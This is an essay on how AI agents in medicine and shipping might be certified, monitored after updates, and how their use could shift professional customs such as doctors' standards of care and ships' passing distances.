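An agent that can discuss any illness doesn't fit well into either of the systems American medicine uses to authorise doctors and devices. State boards give doctors a broad licence, and custom and the threat of discipline keep a skin specialist from attempting heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that diagnoses or recommends treatment, but only for a stated use.

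The FDA addresses the problem of updates with a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works for a program that reads X-rays and needs retraining for a new scanner, but less well for a general agent, because a developer who replaces the underlying model may not be able to predict what will change.

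Utah has tried something closer to a supervised residency. In January 2026, the state announced a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew that class by itself. The state relaxed some rules for the trial and did not give the system a medical licence.

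Reviewing 250 cases is reasonable for finding common mistakes. But if the doctors find no serious error in those cases, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in every 1,000 renewals. Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Doctors seldom agree that closely on difficult cases, so most of these were probably straightforward or the definition of a match was generous. The harder part of the custom is noticing when a renewal should not be routine, for example when a patient mentions in passing that she now gets breathless on the stairs.

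The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it. The bill does not specify how to establish that the system follows "the usual course of professional practice", which the rule on controlled drugs requires of prescribers.

### Six possible certifiers

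| Certifier | What it knows | What it stands to gain or lose | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profession | The custom, including its unwritten parts | Members' work, income and reputation | Its members, and the state that gives it powers |
| A regulator | The law and accident records | Blame for accidents, or for driving an industry away | Ministers, legislators and courts |
| A classification society | Ships' systems and how to inspect them | Fees from owners who can go elsewhere | Flag states, clients and sometimes courts |
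| An insurer | Which failures lead to claims, and their cost | Premiums and payouts | Its owners and financial regulators |
| The developer's expert panel | The agent and its known faults | Continued work from the developer | The developer |
| The public | Which risks it bears and will accept | Cheaper, safer services, or injuries | Nobody in particular |

The developer's panel knows the agent best but is the least independent. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved. A developer's panel is still useful for finding faults early, as long as someone else decides whether the agent passes.

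Classification societies have a milder version of the same conflict, since the shipowner pays for the inspection. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the society that had renewed the ship's certificate partly responsible for the oil spill. The prospect of such judgments gives societies a reason to be careful. The societies have also helped to shape the new system. According to IMO, their international association proposed changes to the certificate forms that its members may issue. That was sensible, because they will have to use the forms, but they know more about equipment and software than about how a prudent officer behaves.

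Insurers lose money when an agent causes harm, so their interests are closer to the public's than a developer's are. They also have reason to worry about shared faults, which could bring claims from 100 ships at once. But a new agent has no claims history for insurers to use in setting a price. Insurers also care less about harm that nobody claims for, such as the loss of nets by fishermen on the foggy coast who cannot identify the ship.

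A regulator has the best claim to make the final decision, because courts and voters can hold it to account, but it often lacks the necessary knowledge. In the IMO debate, delegates pointed out that many developing countries don't have the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. An owner can also register a ship in a country with less strict checks. The MASS Code limits this a little by cancelling the certificate when a ship changes flag, but the new flag state then decides whether the ship qualifies for another.

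The public can legitimately decide how much risk to accept, as it began to do in the British workshops. But it takes mariners to judge whether a tanker turned early enough, so the profession is hard to replace as a source of evidence about the custom. The sensible arrangement is for a regulator to choose the practitioners, set the passing standard and sign the certificate, while the practitioners advise on conduct, much as nautical assessors advise a judge.

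### Would a profession protect its own work?

Practitioners may fail a competent agent because it threatens their jobs. Some have already tried to shut out human competitors. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, after dentists had complained about the newcomers' low prices. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that such a board is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Seafarers have more at stake than the dentists did. In the IMO debate, the Cook Islands asked how the large number of seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, would move to other work.

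A regulator can measure officers' bias against agents, and remove much of it, by hiding whether an officer or an agent was steering. Suppose a panel of officers watches 200 recorded encounters, half steered by officers and half by an agent, without being told which are which. It passes 85 of the officers' encounters and 84 of the agent's. A second panel, drawn at random from the same group, sees the same recordings with labels and passes 86 and 65. The labels reduced the agent's passes by 19, so the regulator should use the first panel's verdict.

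The second panel's members may reasonably suspect, without being selfish, that an agent that did well here could fail strangely elsewhere, and a label is relevant to that prediction. The regulator can test the suspicion by asking them where they expect the agent to fail and adding those situations to the exam. It should give less weight to objections that lead to no testable case.

Hiding the labels does not correct for a bad custom that the panel shares, such as travelling at 18 knots on the foggy coast. Self-interest can make this worse, because members who failed the agent for its speed would be condemning their own practice. The regulator therefore still has to apply the written rules and consult outsiders, whatever the panel decides.

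### After an update

A regulator cannot convene a full panel every time a developer changes a model, but it can keep a private set of recorded encounters and run each new version through them. If the new version acts differently in 12 of 500, the panel needs to judge only those 12. If it acts the same in all 500, it probably behaves differently in fewer than 0.6% of similar encounters. The developer must not see the set, or it could train the agent on those cases.

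If the panel rejects one of the 12 changes, the regulator can refuse the new version and leave the old one in service. The last approved version also eases the problem of suspending every copy at once, because 100 ships with a faulty update could go back to it and stay in service. The certificate could require the developer to keep that version ready to reinstall.

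## Can AI change the custom it is judged by?

A panel of officers is an independent check on an agent only if the officers' standards don't come from agents. That is easy to arrange when the first autonomous ships sail. Twenty years later, the officers may have trained with AI advice on the bridge and spent much of their careers passing autonomous ships. If their idea of good seamanship has shifted towards what agents do, agents will pass the test more easily without being any better.

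AI could change a custom in several ways. Courts and colleagues may come to expect practitioners to use AI. Practitioners may copy it, and they may lose skills they no longer practise. Agents' conduct also becomes part of the record from which people and later agents learn what is normal.

### Does a doctor have to use the better machine?

Suppose a program finds more early tumours on scans than the average radiologist does, and a radiologist working without it misses a tumour that it would probably have found. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that in English law the program's better average does not by itself make the radiologist negligent.

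One reason is that a program may beat the average radiologist and still be worse than a particular one. A program with good average results may also do poorly for some patients, such as members of minorities who seldom appear in the training data. The risk is also hard to estimate. Under a formula from Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Berz argues that nobody can estimate that probability for a particular patient without knowing much more about the program than doctors usually do.

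Berz would therefore impose a duty to use a program only if a regulator had approved it and a body such as NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, had recommended it. Doctors would also have to know enough about its data and limits to judge where it works. A radiologist who then did not use it would have to explain why. She could say that the patient had refused or that the program was not designed for such a case, but general unease would not be enough. She would have a duty to follow a particular result only if she could also find out, in clinical terms, what it was based on.

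Berz expects that once doctors generally accept a program as reliable for some task, using it may become part of ordinary competence, and courts will then apply *Bolam* and *Bolitho* in the usual way. Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) put more weight on performance in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, which is mainly about Japan. They suggest that as AI improves and its use becomes general, failing to use a high-performing system could itself be a breach of duty.

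Both articles accept that using AI may become part of the standard of care, but they disagree about whether good results and wide use are enough, or whether an official body must endorse the program and doctors must be able to interpret it. Berz's argument is strong for a single doctor with an unfamiliar program, but weaker for a hospital that ignores good trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the reading work by 44%. The trial compared two ways of running a whole service, so it doesn't matter whether the program could beat a particular radiologist. A service that ignored several such trials might be in the same position as the tug owners who had no radios, even if nobody could explain how the program reads a scan.

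Wide use without trials is much weaker evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a later study found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A court that looked only at how many hospitals used it might have concluded that good doctors rely on it.

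### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

Doctors may start following AI advice before any court says they must, because they expect jurors to blame them if they don't. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and she is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

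*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults. The study also included 248 German physicians, surveyed in 2023 and 2024, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings. Higher ratings mean participants found the doctor's decision more reasonable.

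| Dose given | AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans in 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points to a doctor's rating whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose added 0.68. Both effects were smaller in the repeat, at 0.42 and 0.29. The Americans therefore gave the AI's advice more weight than the medical custom. German adults gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's advice. The German physicians rated doctors who followed the AI more highly, but their ratings showed no clear effect of the standard dose, perhaps because the sample was small.

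Missing something that the AI has found seems especially hard to defend. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient if the case did not mention AI, 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. When participants learned how often the program's negative results were wrong, the share who blamed a radiologist for missing a bleed that the program had also missed fell from a half to a third.

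A follow-up with 282 people used the same kind of case and varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

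These experiments are good evidence of how people react to a short story about AI, but weaker evidence of what a jury would decide after hearing experts from both sides. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial. But doctors can find it risky to disagree with the AI without knowing exactly what a jury would do. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, worries that radiologists will order extra scans and tests because the consequences of wrongly contradicting the AI are too serious.

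This could change custom without any court ruling. If many doctors follow AI advice to protect themselves, following it becomes usual practice, and the next doctor who disagrees is departing from custom as well as from the AI. Jurors may see following AI advice as customary even before it is. Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision, and accepting the AI's advice made a decision seem more common as well as more reasonable.

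### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Go players have developed customs about good opening moves over centuries, and professional games are recorded in full, so Go is an unusually good case for studying what experts do when a machine plays better than they do.

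Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move the program could find. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

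Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the move that first departed from recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse on the researchers' quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was 0.09. Some unfamiliar moves had presumably been bad mainly because players had little idea which ones were worth trying.

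Shin and colleagues found that memorising the program's moves explains only part of the professionals' improvement. About 40% of human moves matched the program's, and the other 60% improved too. Players also improved after move 20, by which point nearly every game has reached a new position, and they got better at answering moves that the program would not have played. They seem to have learned something about how to judge a position.

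Access to the programs probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who could not use the new software. They did not improve significantly, but their peers outside the army did. The paper also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, which suggests that new members of a profession may be the first to adopt an AI's habits.

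Human go players now play more like AI. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as an AlphaGo-type program. But opening customs may have changed less than the excitement suggested. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disturbed the mix of openings only modestly and briefly. The two findings are compatible, because Beheim focused on the first few moves and Shin's team looked at the first 60.

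Experts copied authorities long before AI. Beheim describes an opening move in Go that was popular until 1996, when the great player Go Seigen called it poor. It then vanished from professional games, despite a respectable record of wins. A program that many people consult could have the same influence over thousands of decisions a day.

People may also pick up words that chatbots use unusually often. This copying would be harder to measure than copying in Go, because a speaker may be reading a script that a chatbot helped write, and speech has no score to show whether the new words are better.

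Copying helped Go players because the program played better than they did and each game had a winner. Professionals also copy bad advice. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so these figures overstate the likely effect in a clinic. They still show that long experience only partly protects readers from bad advice.

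### When skills fade

An agent can also change a custom by taking over work that people used to practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. The study covered only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the system.

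In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Other explanations remain because the study was observational. Once the centres could choose whether to use AI, the patients who had procedures without it may have differed from earlier patients. The two periods also fell at different times of year and lasted only three months each, too short to tell whether the doctors would have recovered. The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between patients, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of fading skill among diagnosing doctors and treats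 the result as an early signal.

If the effect is real, it could make an agent look better than it is. Suppose an AI system finds adenomas in 30% of patients and unaided doctors find them in 28%, so the system leads by two points. If the doctors' unaided rate falls to 22%, the lead grows to eight points, although the system has not changed. A regulator who compared the system only with current doctors might raise its rating, and a hospital might conclude that unaided doctors are no longer good enough and let them work alone even less often.

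This doesn't mean that the doctors should have gone without the system. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may well be better off with a somewhat less skilled doctor and a good machine, at least until the machine fails. Ships' officers face the same trade-off with satellite navigation. Ueda and colleagues think a doctor's duty of care should include keeping a basic ability to diagnose without AI.

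### Agents in the traffic record

At sea, agents will influence practice even if no officer deliberately copies them, because their tracks will be in the same records as those of other ships. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023), in *COLREG 2*, simulated what those tracks might look like. They took three situations in Scandinavian and Baltic waters, each with three ships and little room to manoeuvre, that experienced navigators had already handled in a simulator, and had software control all three ships.

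Some runs used a Wärtsilä system, still in development, that normally advises human officers. The researchers set it to react 12 or 18 minutes before the closest approach and to keep clear a zone extending either about 0.4 miles or 1.0 mile ahead. Other runs mixed it with a second program, which reacted when a crossing ship was 30 ship lengths away and aimed to pass five lengths behind it (between 0.4 and 0.5 miles for the ships in the simulation).

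Some combinations of programs produced orderly tracks much like the navigators' own. In others, ships turned erratically, in ways that the officer of a nearby vessel could hardly have predicted. The navigators' tracks were consistently orderly, even though the navigators differed in experience and taste for risk, and perhaps in how they read the COLREGs. Each program was a reasonable attempt to follow the same rules, and the erratic tracks came from combining them.

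Weber and colleagues judged the tracks by eye and tested only a few settings, in calm water with almost perfect sensors. Newer software may do much better. All the ships in these runs were autonomous, so the results don't show how officers would respond. The report recommends testing mixed traffic and comparing autonomous ships with human-operated ones. That seems right, because officers who keep meeting erratic ships might start to turn earlier or leave more room, and later records would then show a change in human practice that nobody had wanted.

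A developer can't tell from an ordinary position record whether software was steering. An agent that learned from ten years of such records would learn partly from other agents' behavior, including their mistakes.

### A simple model of drift

The following model illustrates how these influences could add up, using invented numbers and the passing distances from the earlier example. Officers learn in training to pass at a distance *h*, here 1.0 nautical mile. In practice, they give that norm a weight *k* and the remaining weight to *A*, last year's average for all ships. Agents make up a share *s* of the traffic and copy *A* with a bias *b*, which is negative if they pass closer.

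- Officers' distance this year: kh + (1 − k)A
- Agents' distance this year: A + b
- New average: (1 − s)(kh + (1 − k)A) + s(A + b)

The average stops moving when the new value equals the old one:

A = h + sb / ((1 − s)k)

The numerator is how far agents push the average each year, and the denominator is how strongly the officers' training pulls it back. As agents take a larger share of the traffic, they push the average further and fewer officers remain to pull it back.

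Let *k* be 0.1 and *b* be −0.05 miles, about 93 metres. If one ship in ten is an agent, the average settles near 0.94 miles, and hardly anyone would notice. If half the ships are agents, it settles at 0.5 miles. Officers then pass at 0.55 miles and agents at 0.45, although every officer was taught to pass at 1.0 miles. The average falls slowly, by only 46 metres in the first year, and is still 0.8 miles after ten years.

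When agents make up more than two-thirds of the traffic, the formula gives a negative passing distance. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as a collision or a reprimand, must have happened by then. Unlike the officers in the model, real officers react when a close pass frightens them, and their complaints would slow or stop the drift. A minimum distance in the agents' software would also stop it, but the average distance would settle only slightly above whatever minimum the developer chose.

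The model also assumes that all agents err in the same direction. If half of them passed 0.05 miles too close and half passed 0.05 miles too wide, the average would stay at 1.0 miles. A shared error is plausible when many ships run the same software, and the imitation model trained on Singapore traffic passed other ships much closer than human officers had. A developer who measured and removed the bias would end the drift.

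A fixed *h* is probably the most optimistic assumption. Training schools employ former officers, who may teach what they are used to. If the schools taught last year's average, the distance would keep falling, by 0.025 miles a year with agents running half the ships. Fading skills could also reduce the distance by lowering *k*, since officers who seldom steer may trust their training less. If *k* were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the average distance in half-automated traffic would fall towards zero.

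Go suggests another way to avoid the drift in the model, which happens because agents copy an average that other agents have already shifted. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, so changes in human play could not change its moves. Human players could move towards its way of playing and then stop.

### When is the change welcome?

Agents could also improve a custom. On the foggy coast, 90 of 100 officers hold 18 knots and the other ten slow to 10, for an average of 17.2 knots. If agents that always slowed to 10 knots made up half the traffic, the average would fall to 13.6. Officers who considered 18 knots normal would see ships around them slowing down, and an owner would find it harder to tell a court that everyone goes that fast.

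A larger margin is not always better. With a bias of +0.05 miles and half the traffic automated, the margin in the model settles at 1.5 miles. In open water this uses a little more fuel, but off Skagen there may be no room for it.

Closer passing could be an improvement too, if better steering and shared routes make it safe. But officers might copy the distance without having those safeguards. Two agents may pass at 0.4 miles because each knows the other's next turn. An officer who sees this every day might pass a third ship at the same distance without knowing where it will turn. A doctor who copies an AI in skipping a test could make the same mistake if the AI skips it only after checking 200 items in the patient's record.

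So the reason for a change matters more than its direction, and somebody has to be able to state that reason and test it. The Go players could test theirs in every game they played. Few professions have such a test, and without one a gradual change can become a normalization of deviance, in which standards slip even though no human relaxed them on purpose.

### Keeping the human custom in view

Labelling the AI's actions in the records is the easiest precaution. Go's records name the players, so Beheim could identify 51 AI players and remove their 828 games. Ships' records could work the same way if autonomous ships broadcast a signal that identified them, as nearly all the mariners in the Kobe survey wanted. The signal would have to show whether an officer or software was steering, because many ships will switch between the two during a voyage. Hospitals could record whether a doctor made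 a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's.

Labels let a developer choose what an agent copies. The next table uses the same model, and officers still follow the average of all traffic.

| What agents copy, with the same bias | Settled average, 10% agents | Settled average, 50% agents |
|---|---|---|
| All of last year's traffic | 0.94 miles | 0.50 miles |
| Last year's human-steered ships | 0.95 miles | 0.75 miles |
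| A fixed record from before agents arrived | 0.97 miles | 0.95 miles |

Leaving agents' tracks out of the training data halves the drift when agents are half the traffic, but doesn't end it, because the officers have adapted to the agents. Human data in Go shows a similar influence, since Beheim's remaining games include many by people who had trained with AI. A fixed record works much better in the model, but agents that learned only from ships of the 2020s would hold back real improvements as much as bad habits.

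Human-only panels have a similar weakness, because their officers may now favour 0.55 miles. While there are still people who have worked mostly without AI, the panel needs some of them as members. The regulator should also keep earlier panels' verdicts on its recorded encounters. If a new panel approves passes that an old one rejected, its members can explain what has changed.

Panel members should also commit to a judgment before they see what an AI would do. The radiologists who read a scan twice did this, and their first readings are useful for more than their legal defence. A year of such readings would show how well doctors judge scans unaided and how often the AI changes their minds. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided skill and monitoring of how often clinicians overrule a system, but notes that nobody has yet shown that these measures make care safer. Audits that began before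 the AI arrived would at least have detected a drop in skill like the one in Poland.

Judging the custom by its results is the hardest safeguard to set up, because the results that are easiest to count may not be the ones that matter. In colonoscopy trials, the extra growths found with AI were mostly small, and the trials did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer. The Swedish breast-screening trial counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This is evidence that AI support increased detection without causing more dangerous tumours to be missed, though the trial did not measure deaths.

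At sea, a regulator could count near misses separately according to whether an officer or an agent was in charge of each ship. Suppose that every 1,000 passes at 0.4 miles led to one near miss between two agents, four between two officers, and six between an officer and an agent. The closer distance would then be reasonable between agents but a bad habit whenever an officer was involved. The regulator could let agents pass one another at 0.4 miles but require them to stay the full mile from any ship with an officer in charge.
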